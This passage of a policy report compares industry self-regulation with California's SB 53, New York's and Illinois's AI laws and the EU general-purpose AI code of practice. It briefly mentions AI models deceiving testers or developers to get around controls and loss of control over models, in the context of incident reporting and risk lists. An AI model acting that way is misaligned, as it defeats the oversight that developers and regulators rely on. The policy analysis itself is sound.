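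Boeing had evidence against its assumption. In its final report on the aircraft (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing employees with delegated authority knew about the session but did not tell the FAA. The committee also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39 percent of respondents with this authority said they perceived undue pressure.

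The FAA could have kept more of the work, but it did not understand MCAS well enough to see why it should. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without presenting it to the agency as one complete function. Different FAA staff saw different pieces of it. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 people, while roughly 1,500 people at Boeing worked under the delegation.

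Delegation can work. American airlines achieved an excellent safety record over decades in which manufacturers did much of the certification work, and the FAA has never had enough engineers to do it all. Congress kept the system but narrowed it. A December 2020 law requires the FAA to check assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates decisions on a critical design feature.

### The conditions for success, applied to AI

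Five conditions recur in these cases, though no industry here had all five in full: an outcome that outsiders can measure, inspectors who visit, a regulator that can reject the plan, penalties, and a long record of accidents or losses to learn from.

| Case | Outcome outsiders could measure | Who could reject the plan or method | Consequence of falling short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State toxics planning laws | Yearly releases | In Massachusetts, a state-authorized planner | In Massachusetts, none for ignoring the plan | Releases fell faster |
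| Responsible Care, to 1996 | Yearly releases | Nobody | Expulsion, never used | Members improved no faster |
| German banks | Defaults | Supervisor, model by model | Duty to correct the model | Banks understated risk |
| Offshore safety cases | Leaks, fires and injuries | Regulator, for the whole platform | No operation without acceptance; prosecution | No comparison group |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Little before the first crash | FAA, which delegated much of the work | Loss of certification or delegated authority | Two crashes |

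Without measurement, nobody can tell whether anything else is working. Penalties also depend on it. Bui and Kapon found that factories responded to filing fees and penalties for not reporting only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. For frontier AI, regulators would have to rely on indirect measures such as the success rate of attacks on a filter, and developers produce many of these figures. The German study suggests a way to check them. A government institute could test the same models as the developers. If the developers' results regularly made the models look safer than the institute's did, regulators would have evidence of bias before any harm occurred. They would need many paired tests to be sure, because only a few frontier models appear each year.

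There are so few frontier developers that a small team of inspectors could visit all of them, but that does not guarantee that officials will understand what each one is doing. In Seattle, the FAA had a single company, Boeing, to supervise and still lost track of an important system. Officials need people who can follow a design as it changes, and frontier AI changes much faster than aircraft do.

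The power to reject a plan is the condition most plainly missing from the American state laws. It would help, but the example of the banks shows that it may achieve little if the regulator approves a method once and then relies on the company's own numbers. An agency reviewing AI frameworks would have to examine test results as well as thresholds, and repeat the review when a developer changes its model. The offshore system is a better guide, because it requires the operator to make a case for the whole installation. But a platform operator can use established engineering to estimate how long a wall will withstand a fire, while AI developers have no comparable body of knowledge for estimating how likely a model is to deceive its testers.

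Sanctions matter less when the safe choice is also the cheaper one. This is why the Massachusetts law could do without them, and some AI safety measures are similar. A developer that protects its model weights from thieves is also protecting its most valuable property, so it has good reason to keep that part of its framework. But a developer that delays a release or refuses paying customers loses money while the public gets most of the benefit, so penalties seem most necessary for these commitments. Short and Toffel's finding about explicit threats is a reason not to rely on penalties alone. Companies that make promises under pressure may do the minimum, and developers that had no framework until a law required one are the most likely to do so.

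Frontier AI's largest gap is in accident history. German supervisors often delayed approving a bank's model until there was more data, and they could check a one-year forecast after a year. A frontier model may be replaced before it has any such record, and evidence about its behavior may not apply to its successor. A developer's lack of catastrophes may reflect either care or luck.

The small number of AI developers helps inspectors but makes research harder. Bennear could compare thousands of plants in states with and without planning laws. Researchers cannot make that comparison with a dozen developers that sell the same models everywhere, so they will have to rely on detailed investigations of single events, like the inquiries into Piper Alpha and the 737 MAX. Those inquiries began only after people had died. Offshore regulators learn sooner by counting gas leaks that did not ignite,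 and AI regulators could likewise count near misses if developers report them.

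## United States state laws that leave the content to the developer

California's SB 53 has few of the checks that helped in those industries. No official has to approve a developer's framework before it takes effect, and the act provides for no inspectors or audits. It lists topics developers must write about and penalizes them if they break their own rules. Lawmakers knew this when they passed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 11 hearing, states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

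### The ten topics

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the enacted text, a large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them
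3. applying safeguards in light of those tests
4. reviewing the tests and the adequacy of the safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. revising the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out all of this
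10. managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight.

The list covers most of what a good framework would contain, but the law only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. It does not require developers to hire outside testers, for example, so a developer could write that it relies on its own staff unless it sees a need for anyone else. When that developer releases a model, it must publish a report that includes the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but it can report that none did. The first topic also does not name any standard that a developer has to adopt.

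The duty to comply gives these descriptions legal force, since a company that describes its practice also promises to follow it. Sometimes the promise will be unclear. If a company writes in its framework that specialists "normally" review test results before a release, and they skip one review, the company can reply that it never promised a review every time.

The legislature made more of the decisions about which risks to cover. It defined catastrophic risk and excluded lawful federal government activity and information already available in much the same form from sources other than AI models. The imaginary developer with the biology model might use the second exclusion to argue that the plans its model writes are available in textbooks. If people with the model did much better in the developer's own trial than people with a search engine, that would be evidence against the argument.

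| Decision | What SB 53 settles | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks are covered | Weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks and serious crimes, and loss of control, above a set level of harm | Which scenarios to examine, and whether to add other risks |
| Which thresholds trigger action | Nothing | Every threshold |
| Which measures follow | The framework must discuss safeguards and the security of unreleased weights | Which safeguards to use, and how strong they are |
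| How much remaining risk is accepted | The framework must discuss how the developer reviews its safeguards before release | The acceptance criterion |
| What evidence must show it | The developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results | The tests, the sample sizes, the standard of proof and the role of outsiders |

### Changes, redactions and penalties

A developer must review its framework at least once a year and may change it at any time without anyone's approval. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, but the act sets no standard for that justification. The act also does not specify which version binds the developer before the new one is published. A developer could raise its threshold to get past a bad trial result, release the model without the filter the next day, and publish its reasons four weeks later.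 The Attorney General could argue that the old version still applied on the day of the release.

Developers may also redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Some redactions are sensible, because a detailed test for biological weapons could help someone build one. But if the developer redacts its 20-point threshold, readers can't judge whether it is strict or notice when a model crosses it.

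The act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer could openly run no trials without violating the ban, as long as it did not claim to have run one.

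Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. The act does not specify how to count violations. If a developer offers a model for 90 days without a filter it promised in its framework, a court could find one violation or 90, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $90 million.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given outsiders much more say. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have created a Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks and to set auditing standards. Before training a model, developers would have needed safety protocols that included reasonable measures to prevent critical harm, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers would still have written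 the protocols themselves, but a court could have considered whether their precautions were reasonable, a question courts do not decide under SB 53.

The bill's penalties were also larger. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the bill would have allowed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offense. The bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train, so the maximum for a first offense would have been about $10 million or more.

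In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe consequences. He did not ask the legislature to leave safety standards to companies. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how they were used, and that it was not based on enough evidence. SB 53 also singles out the largest models and adds a revenue test.

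After the veto, Newsom set up a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended principles based on "trust but verify". In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, expanded SB 53 into a transparency bill for the largest AI companies. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits the working group for the approach.

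Lawmakers then narrowed the bill again to address its opponents' concerns. The committee's analysis includes these changes:

| Provision | Earlier version of SB 53 | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Revenue above which a company counts as a large developer | $100 million | $500 million |
| Who can adjust which developers the act covers | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
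| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries for the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |

Three trade associations, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it further. In a joint letter, they welcomed amendments that had changed how much detail a framework had to contain. They also asked lawmakers to give developers at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, and to remove the duty to justify redactions. The enacted text includes neither change.

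Anthropic supported SB 53, praising its use of disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. The company said it already did most of what the bill would require. It also argued that without such a law, companies with increasingly powerful models could have growing incentives to cut back their safety programs to compete.

Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened the law. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes its signing as the end of a years-long lobbying battle. The committee's list supports Winshell's account but does not show which company or association obtained each change. The late amendments mainly removed outside checks and reduced penalties. Lawmakers seem to have made the larger decision, to leave the content of frameworks open, when they replaced SB 1047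 with a transparency bill.

### A reward for promising less

John Bailey of AEI credits the state laws with holding developers to their safety commitments. But developers choose their own commitments, and the laws give them a reason to choose vague ones.

An example with invented numbers shows why. The imaginary developer has to decide between two provisions for its framework:

- **Strict:** It will not release a model until outside testers have tried to get past the biology filter 10,000 times and succeeded no more than ten times.
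- **Vague:** Before releasing a model, it will do the testing that it considers appropriate.

Its managers see a 20 percent chance that, in the coming year, a rival's launch will push them to release a model before the testers have finished. If they do, they expect a 30 percent chance that the Attorney General will find out and win in court. They assume a fine of $1 million. The expected fine under the strict provision is the chance of a breach, times the chance of detection, times the fine:

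0.20 × 0.30 × $1,000,000 = $60,000

The developer can hardly break the vague provision, because it can describe whatever testing it did as the testing it considered appropriate, so its expected fine is close to zero. It saves $60,000 by being vague, even if it would run the same tests under either provision.

Tougher enforcement makes vague provisions more attractive to developers. With the $10 million maximum from the earlier version of SB 53, the expected fine under the strict provision would be $600,000, or $1.8 million if audits also raised the chance of detection to 90 percent. In both cases, the expected fine under the vague provision would still be zero.

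Managers would probably break the promise less often if the fine were higher, which those figures don't take into account. Suppose waiting for the testers would cost $5 million in lost sales. A developer that cared only about money would release early if it expected to pay $300,000 (30 percent of $1 million), but it would wait if it expected to pay $9 million (90 percent of $10 million). Heavier enforcement would then give the public the protection that the strict provision promised. But the developer would face a 20 percent chance of losing $5 million, or $1 million on average, and it could avoid that cost by choosing the vague provision at the start. Coglianese and Lazer's model of planning had a similar result, in which forcing companies to carry out their plans discouraged them from planning.

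A legal minimum would change this calculation. If the law required every framework to state a maximum success rate for attacks on a filter, the vague provision would be unlawful. A larger fine would then make developers more likely to keep their promises without giving them a reason to drop the number. They could still choose a lenient number, unless the law limited that too.

A $60,000 fine is about 0.01 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, so the fine alone probably won't determine how a developer writes its framework. Its lawyers may worry more about the cost and embarrassment of an investigation, which companies that made clear promises also face.

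Public criticism and customer demands push in the other direction. Frameworks are public, so journalists and researchers can compare them and criticize the weakest. This probably helps, but a broken promise makes a better news story than a vague one, so publicity can also encourage developers to make vague promises. A bank that builds its services on a model may want specific commitments about security, and it can choose a different supplier if it doesn't get them. It has less reason to ask about biological weapons, because the harm would fall mostly on people outside the contract.

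Employee reports can also make a vague framework less useful to a developer. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the developer has not broken any commitment. Those employees could still warn the Attorney General about a dangerous release, but a vague framework would make it harder for the Attorney General to act under the law.

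The threat of stricter law may be the strongest of these pressures at the moment. On September 18, 2026, Newsom signed an executive order that raises the possibility of placing state-approved verifiers inside frontier AI companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Developers that want to avoid such measures have a reason to show that the present system works. But every developer would benefit if lawmakers passed no stricter law, even one with a weak framework, so each may prefer to leave the burdensome promises to the others. That strategy is riskier with so few developers than it would be in a larger industry, because one conspicuously weak framework could be enough to prompt a new law.

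### Almost nothing, or evidence for later rules

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that SB 53 would allow a large company to declare that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it does not consider them important. A company that had promised more could drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. The act also would not require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it found in a model already in use.

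The last two points follow from the text, except that a developer has to publish a justification with a material change. The claim about promising nothing is plausible but less certain. The committee's phrase "whether and how" supports it, since a company can answer "whether" with a no. But the act defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and it instructs courts to interpret its provisions liberally to carry out its purposes. The Attorney General could argue that a page saying the company does nothing is not a framework. That argument would be much weaker against a company with one lenient threshold and a poor filter. So a developer might have to promise something, but it could be very little.

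Singer and colleagues, in the Carnegie report of November 2026, defend SB 53 as a way to learn. Policymakers face what they call an evidence dilemma, because acting too early may entrench rules that don't work and waiting may leave the public exposed. The law is supposed to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence about risks and safeguards, which lawmakers can use to write better rules later. On this view, leaving the content to developers is useful because they can try different methods while nobody knows which is best. The report's contributors include Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group behind the law and has since joined Anthropic. One of its advisers now works at OpenAI, and another contributor works at the state office that receives developers' reports.

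This defense depends on what developers disclose. The legislature found that the state needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but SB 53 standardizes little beyond the topics. One developer might report how much its model helped beginners in a trial, while another reports a score on a multiple-choice biology exam. A lawmaker could not tell from these results which model was more dangerous. If a framework mentions only "appropriate" testing, its readers learn even less. The incentive to be vague therefore weakens the main argument for leaving the content to developers.

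Incident reports have a similar gap. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but lawmakers narrowed the definition to address opponents' concerns. The theft of a model's weights now counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Developers therefore don't have to report many near misses of the kind that offshore regulators learned from. But if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, the developer must report it even if nobody gets hurt, unless it happened in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

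Lawmakers can still learn things from disclosure that they would not otherwise know. If three developers dropped the same test within a year and published their reasons, the legislature could compare the old and new versions of each framework and ask whether the test was useless or just inconvenient.

The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a good first step for transparency, and Singer and colleagues write that it should not be the final chapter. The advocacy group mainly objects to copying SB 53 into federal law. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could plausibly turn new evidence into new rules, whereas Congress can take years to update a statute even when most people agree that it should. The argument that disclosure will lead to better rules is therefore stronger for a California law than for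 a federal one, unless Congress also gives an agency the power to write those rules.

The working group wanted more verification than California adopted. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group warned in its report that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent verification is necessary. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, requires incident reports and lets the Attorney General sue, but lawmakers dropped the audit requirement. Illinois has since included one in its own law.

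### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act originally banned the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation considered that version better than SB 53 because it required reasonable safeguards, which would have let the state bring a case against a company whose framework was too weak.

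Governor Kathy Hochul approved the act on the condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment brought New York "neatly into alignment with California", according to IAPP's *The New Frontier*. It removed the ban on risky releases, and with it the main way for a court to judge the content of a framework. The most important remaining addition is an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to administer the act, so at least some officials will be responsible for paying attention to these documents.

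Illinois's SB 315 covers the same ten topics as California's law and uses the same wording about how a developer "approaches" them. It also requires a yearly independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's requirements, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. Because the auditor reviews compliance, it would not have to decide whether a 40-person trial was large enough.

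The Illinois act also allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. In the invented example, suppose the developer has broken its framework once before and the audit raises the chance of detection to 90 percent. The expected fine would be 0.20 × 0.90 × $3,000,000, or $540,000, under the strict provision, nine times the California figure, and still zero under the vague one. The Illinois act makes developers more likely to follow their frameworks, but it also gives them more reason to commit to less in them.

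Some of the smaller additions should improve the evidence. Developers in Illinois must publish their test summaries in a machine-readable format, which makes them easier to compare, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. They also pay the cost of administering the act. From 2029, the state's emergency management agency must publish a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to the law.

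### Agencies with little power over content

Neither California's law nor Illinois's gives a state agency the power to write the missing standards. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can adopt regulations only to let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule. The Department of Technology can only recommend which models and developers the act should cover. Future of Privacy Forum notes that the final version removed a rulemaking power that an earlier version gave the Attorney General. That power concerned the definition of a covered developer, so it would not have let the Attorney General set a threshold for biological weapons or require a particular test.

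New York is less clear, because the office that administers its act may need to issue rules about how companies comply. Rules about forms, deadlines and filing would be easy to justify. A rule that set a capability threshold would be harder to defend, because the act is modeled on California's, which requires developers to describe the thresholds they use. A developer could argue that the office was adding a standard that the legislature had deliberately removed.

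The Illinois agency can prescribe the form of the ownership statements that large developers file, and it can set up the system for reporting incidents. It could also affect the content of frameworks indirectly, because it must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that meet certain conditions, including equivalent incident reporting and independent audits. A developer can then follow a designated federal document instead of the state act, and Illinois will treat it as complying to the extent that it meets the federal requirements. If a federal agency published guidance with its own thresholds and tests, a developer could bind itself to those, and failing to meet them would violate Illinois law. But a developer that preferred its own thresholds could keep its own framework.

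## The European code of practice and who wrote it

The European Union's legislators also left the content of safety frameworks open, but the AI Act provides for a shared code of practice that spells out what its broad duties involve. Thirteen outside experts wrote the first code between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. It specifies far more of a framework's content than any American state law does, but still lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

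### From Article 55 to the code

Article 55 of the Act covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act uses "provider" to mean a company that puts a model on the market. According to RGPD's *Article 55*, a provider must evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at the European level, track and report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the computers that run it.

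The definition of systemic risk is broad. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most powerful models, be able to spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the European market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition contains no numbers, unlike those of American states, which define a catastrophe by the number of deaths and the dollar value of damage. Article 55 doesn't state how far a provider has to reduce a risk either.

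Article 56 requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to encourage and facilitate codes that fill in the detail. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rules for these models. The Council and the Parliament later drafted some, but neither suggested codes, which legislators added during the final closed negotiations. The idea apparently came from a November 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy opposed "un-tested norms" for these models and proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct instead.

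A code of practice was also attractive because it could be written faster than formal standards. The EU normally leaves technical detail to European standards bodies, but Soder and Prović (2025) point out in *From Code to Compliance* that this can take years, and the duties were due to apply from August 2025.

A code has no special legal value until public authorities have assessed it. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judge whether it adequately covers the duties in the Act. Both endorsed the code on August 1, 2025, one day before the duties began to apply, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*. Because the Commission could have written its own rules if the process had failed, companies had a reason to help produce a code they could accept. The Commission and the Board used the same procedure in July 2026 to approve a second code, on labeling AI-generated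 content, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

### What a company gains by signing

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines to sign is still bound by the duties in Article 55. If it doesn't follow a harmonised standard either, it has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

A harmonised standard would give companies more protection than the code does. A provider that follows one gains a presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers, so the Commission would have to show why the provider had still broken the law. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, written before the text was final, described adherence to an approved code as creating the same presumption. But the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states in its objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive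 evidence of compliance". A signatory could therefore follow every measure and still be found in breach of Article 55. No harmonised standard for these models exists yet, so the code is the best protection available.

The Commission says it will generally trust signatories more and focus on whether they keep their commitments, which it can also take into account when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

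Signing could also have a drawback. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* raises the possibility that some companies will refuse to sign because they expect officials to start with companies that made specific promises and broke them. Developers under SB 53 have a similar incentive to choose vague provisions over strict ones. The incentive is weaker in Europe, because a company that doesn't sign must still satisfy Article 55 and has no agreed text to point to.

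As adopted in 2024, the Act also allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" throughout the EU, without explaining what that meant. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* compares one reading to German labor law, under which the state can extend a wage agreement to employers who never signed it. On a narrower reading, general validity only confirms that the code applies in every member state. The difference matters to a company deciding whether to sign, because on the broader reading the code might later bind it even if it refuses.

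### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The AI Office invited participants in July 2024 and received 427 submissions to its first consultation. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on September 30. The law required a finished code by May 2, 2025, which left seven months to write it.

Four working groups divided up the subject. One dealt with transparency and copyright. The others covered how to identify and assess systemic risks, how to reduce them by technical means, and how a company should manage them internally. The chairs of the three safety groups were Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna; Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They and six vice-chairs wrote the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on frameworks.

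The AI Office chose all 13 chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence and did not pay them. Most worked for institutions outside the EU, including Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge. Unlike European standards bodies, they did not have to seek consensus, so they could adopt a rule that most participants opposed. But they worked closely with the AI Office, which gave them legal advice and would later judge the finished code.

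| Version | Published | Form |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 14, 2024 | 36 pages of measures and sub-measures |
| Second draft | December 19, 2024 | 66 pages of commitments, measures and performance indicators |
| Third draft | March 11, 2025 | Separate sections, with 16 commitments on systemic risk |
| Final text | July 10, 2025 | Three chapters, with ten commitments on safety and security |

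Model providers had better access to the drafters than anyone else. They had their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants met the chairs as a group in four plenary sessions at which few of them could speak. Anyone could ask for a separate meeting. Everyone in the working groups could submit written comments, but they had little time. The opening statement in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) set a deadline of March 30, less than three weeks after publication.

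This unequal treatment has some basis in the Act, under which providers can participate in drawing up a code while civil society groups, academics and others "may support the process". It also has a practical justification, since providers know most about how their models work and have to carry out the code. But a regulator that relies on companies for knowledge gives them a chance to leave out whatever is inconvenient, as Coglianese and Lazer warned about plans that firms write themselves. Independent drafters with their own expertise, such as Bengio, who already understood safety evaluations, partly remedied this.

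### What changed along the way

In their rule on outside testers, the drafters settled a dispute that legislators had left open. The Act's preamble mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate", which a provider could read as permission to rely on its own staff. During discussion of the second draft, civil society organizations pressed for mandatory external assessments. Industry representatives replied that the code should not impose duties beyond those in the Act, and AI companies generally preferred to assess themselves.

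The final chapter made outside testing the rule. Besides testing its model itself, a provider must have qualified independent evaluators test it. The evaluators can't depend on the provider for money, operations or management. They must get adequate time and access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable testing period for most risks.

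Companies obtained two exceptions to the requirement for outside evaluators. A provider can go without them if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already covered. It can also do so if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must count the lack of outside testing as an extra source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The first exception is narrow because, with minor allowances, the new model can't score higher than the old one on tests of general ability or of the dangerous ability in question. A company could use it for a smaller, cheaper model but not for its most capable model so far.

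Civil society therefore won most of this argument, although the chapter gives evaluators less power than an auditor could have. Evaluators test the model rather than the framework, and the chapter doesn't require anyone outside the company to judge before release whether a 20-point threshold is sensible. The company can also go ahead against an evaluator's advice if it explains its decision to the AI Office.

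The final code gives employees who report dangers less protection than earlier drafts did. Soder and Prović note that earlier drafts contained provisions on whistleblowers, while the final text refers to an existing EU directive that would probably not protect staff in the United States, where most frontier developers are. The final chapter does list a policy of not retaliating against employees, but only as one example of a healthy "risk culture". The chairs seem to have thought more was needed, as they recommended in a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that the AI Office open a dedicated whistleblower channel with the option of anonymity.

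The drafters also removed the performance indicators from the final text. In the second draft, these had formed a third layer of detail under the commitments and measures. Their removal fits the industry's complaint that the code was too prescriptive, but it does not prove that companies brought about the change, since the drafters also had to shorten a long document and merged many provisions.

Other participants also made requests, and some stood to gain financially. Booth and Woolslayer, in *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, write that their employer HackerOne recommended adversarial testing, vulnerability disclosure and bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find security flaws. All three appear in the final text. HackerOne sells such services, but they are also ordinary good practice in computer security, so the drafters may well have included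 them anyway.

According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, a group of members of the European Parliament alleged that the Commission had allowed public transparency provisions to be removed at the last minute and that the final text contained weaker rules on assessing and mitigating risk. One of them, Brando Benifei, said that providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the code. Leading members still described the result as a compromise that kept the core protections.

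It is hard to tell who was responsible for each change. The chairs signed a declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval. The published drafts show what was deleted, but not which meeting or letter led to a deletion. In California, a committee at least listed the amendments that lawmakers had made to satisfy opponents.

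### How the chapter fills in a framework

A signatory must adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework and follow four steps before putting each new model on the market: identify the systemic risks, analyze them, decide whether they are acceptable, and reduce those that are not. After reducing a risk, the company must repeat the steps from the beginning.

Biological weapons are on the chapter's list of risks that every signatory must assess, so the developer couldn't leave them out. The list has four entries:

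- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

American state laws cover similar risks, except for manipulation. Under the European code, the developer also has to consider a much longer list of possible harms, including discrimination, environmental damage and concentration of power, and decide which of them are systemic under the Act's definition. A hiring tool that discriminates against women, for example, might not qualify, because the risk has to be specific to the most capable models and much weaker ones can discriminate too.

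In the next step, analysis, the developer would have to describe how an attack might happen, test the model, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. Its 40-person trial would probably fall short at this stage, because evaluations must have what the chapter calls internal validity. The chapter's examples of evidence for this include large enough samples and measures of statistical power.

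The developer then applies its own threshold. The chapter calls these thresholds risk tiers and requires them to be measurable and to refer to the model's capabilities. At least one tier must lie above anything the model has reached. If the model raised people's success by 25 points, past the 20-point threshold, the developer would have to set a higher threshold and describe the stronger protections that would apply there. It would also have to estimate when one of its models might reach that threshold.

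The requirement to measure rules out the vaguest provisions that SB 53 permits. A signatory could still choose a lenient number, but it would have to justify its choice to the AI Office. For example, a developer that picked 60 points would have to explain why a model that helps beginners that much poses an acceptable risk.

The chapter also requires an "appropriate" safety margin but lets the developer decide its size. The margin has to allow for the possibility that tests missed something, that the model will improve after release, or that somebody will defeat a safeguard. In the invented trial, the best estimate was 15 points and the limit was 20, so the model would pass with a margin of 3 points but fail with a margin of 10.

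If the risk is too high, the developer can't release the model until it has brought the risk down. To prevent misuse, it can filter content, train the model to refuse, limit access to vetted users or use other methods, as long as they withstand attacks. The drafters were much more specific about security, listing measures such as background checks, a register of every device that stores the model's weights, and encryption with at least 256-bit security. A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose. Its defenses must be designed to protect against at least insiders and a criminal group of roughly ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

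| Decision | What the chapter settles | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks are covered | Four named risks and a procedure for finding others | Which other risks count as systemic, and which scenarios to examine |
| Which thresholds trigger action | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, including one not yet reached | Where each tier lies |
| Which measures follow | Safeguards that withstand attack; a detailed security list or equivalents | Which safeguards to use against misuse |
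| How much remaining risk is accepted | Written criteria, a safety margin, and no release unless the model meets the criteria | The criteria and the size of the margin |
| What evidence must show it | Rigorous tests, usually with outside evaluators, and a full report to the AI Office | The design of the tests and the choice of evaluators |

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has published a template for companies that need a framework. It includes sample tiers, such as one for a model that can carry out certain cyberattacks by itself, but METR notes that this wording "is not prescribed by the Code of Practice". An outside organization could therefore supply thresholds that neither the legislators nor the drafters wrote. A November 2025 version combines the European requirements with those of SB 53. In it, METR (2025) interprets the duty to have a state-of-the-art framework as requiring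 companies to go beyond best practice.

That reading follows the chapter's definitions. Best practice means the methods accepted among providers as the most effective at any given time, and the state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. The standard therefore rises when a company or university finds a better test, without anyone amending the code. But if providers all accept a weak method and nobody develops a better one, the standard stays low. If the AI Office then judged each framework mainly by comparing it with the others, it could repeat the mistake of judges who took employers' grievance procedures as evidence of fairness.

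### A framework filed, not approved

The AI Office receives each framework but doesn't approve it. A signatory must provide an unredacted copy within five business days of "confirming" the framework, which the chapter defines as approving it under the applicable governance procedures. That amounts to the company's own sign-off, so the framework can take effect before any official has read it.

The same is true of the report on each model, in which the company explains why it considers the risk acceptable. The AI Office gets this report no later than the day of release. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter report immediately and the full one up to 15 business days later. Officials could easily be reading the full argument for releasing a model after the public has started using it.

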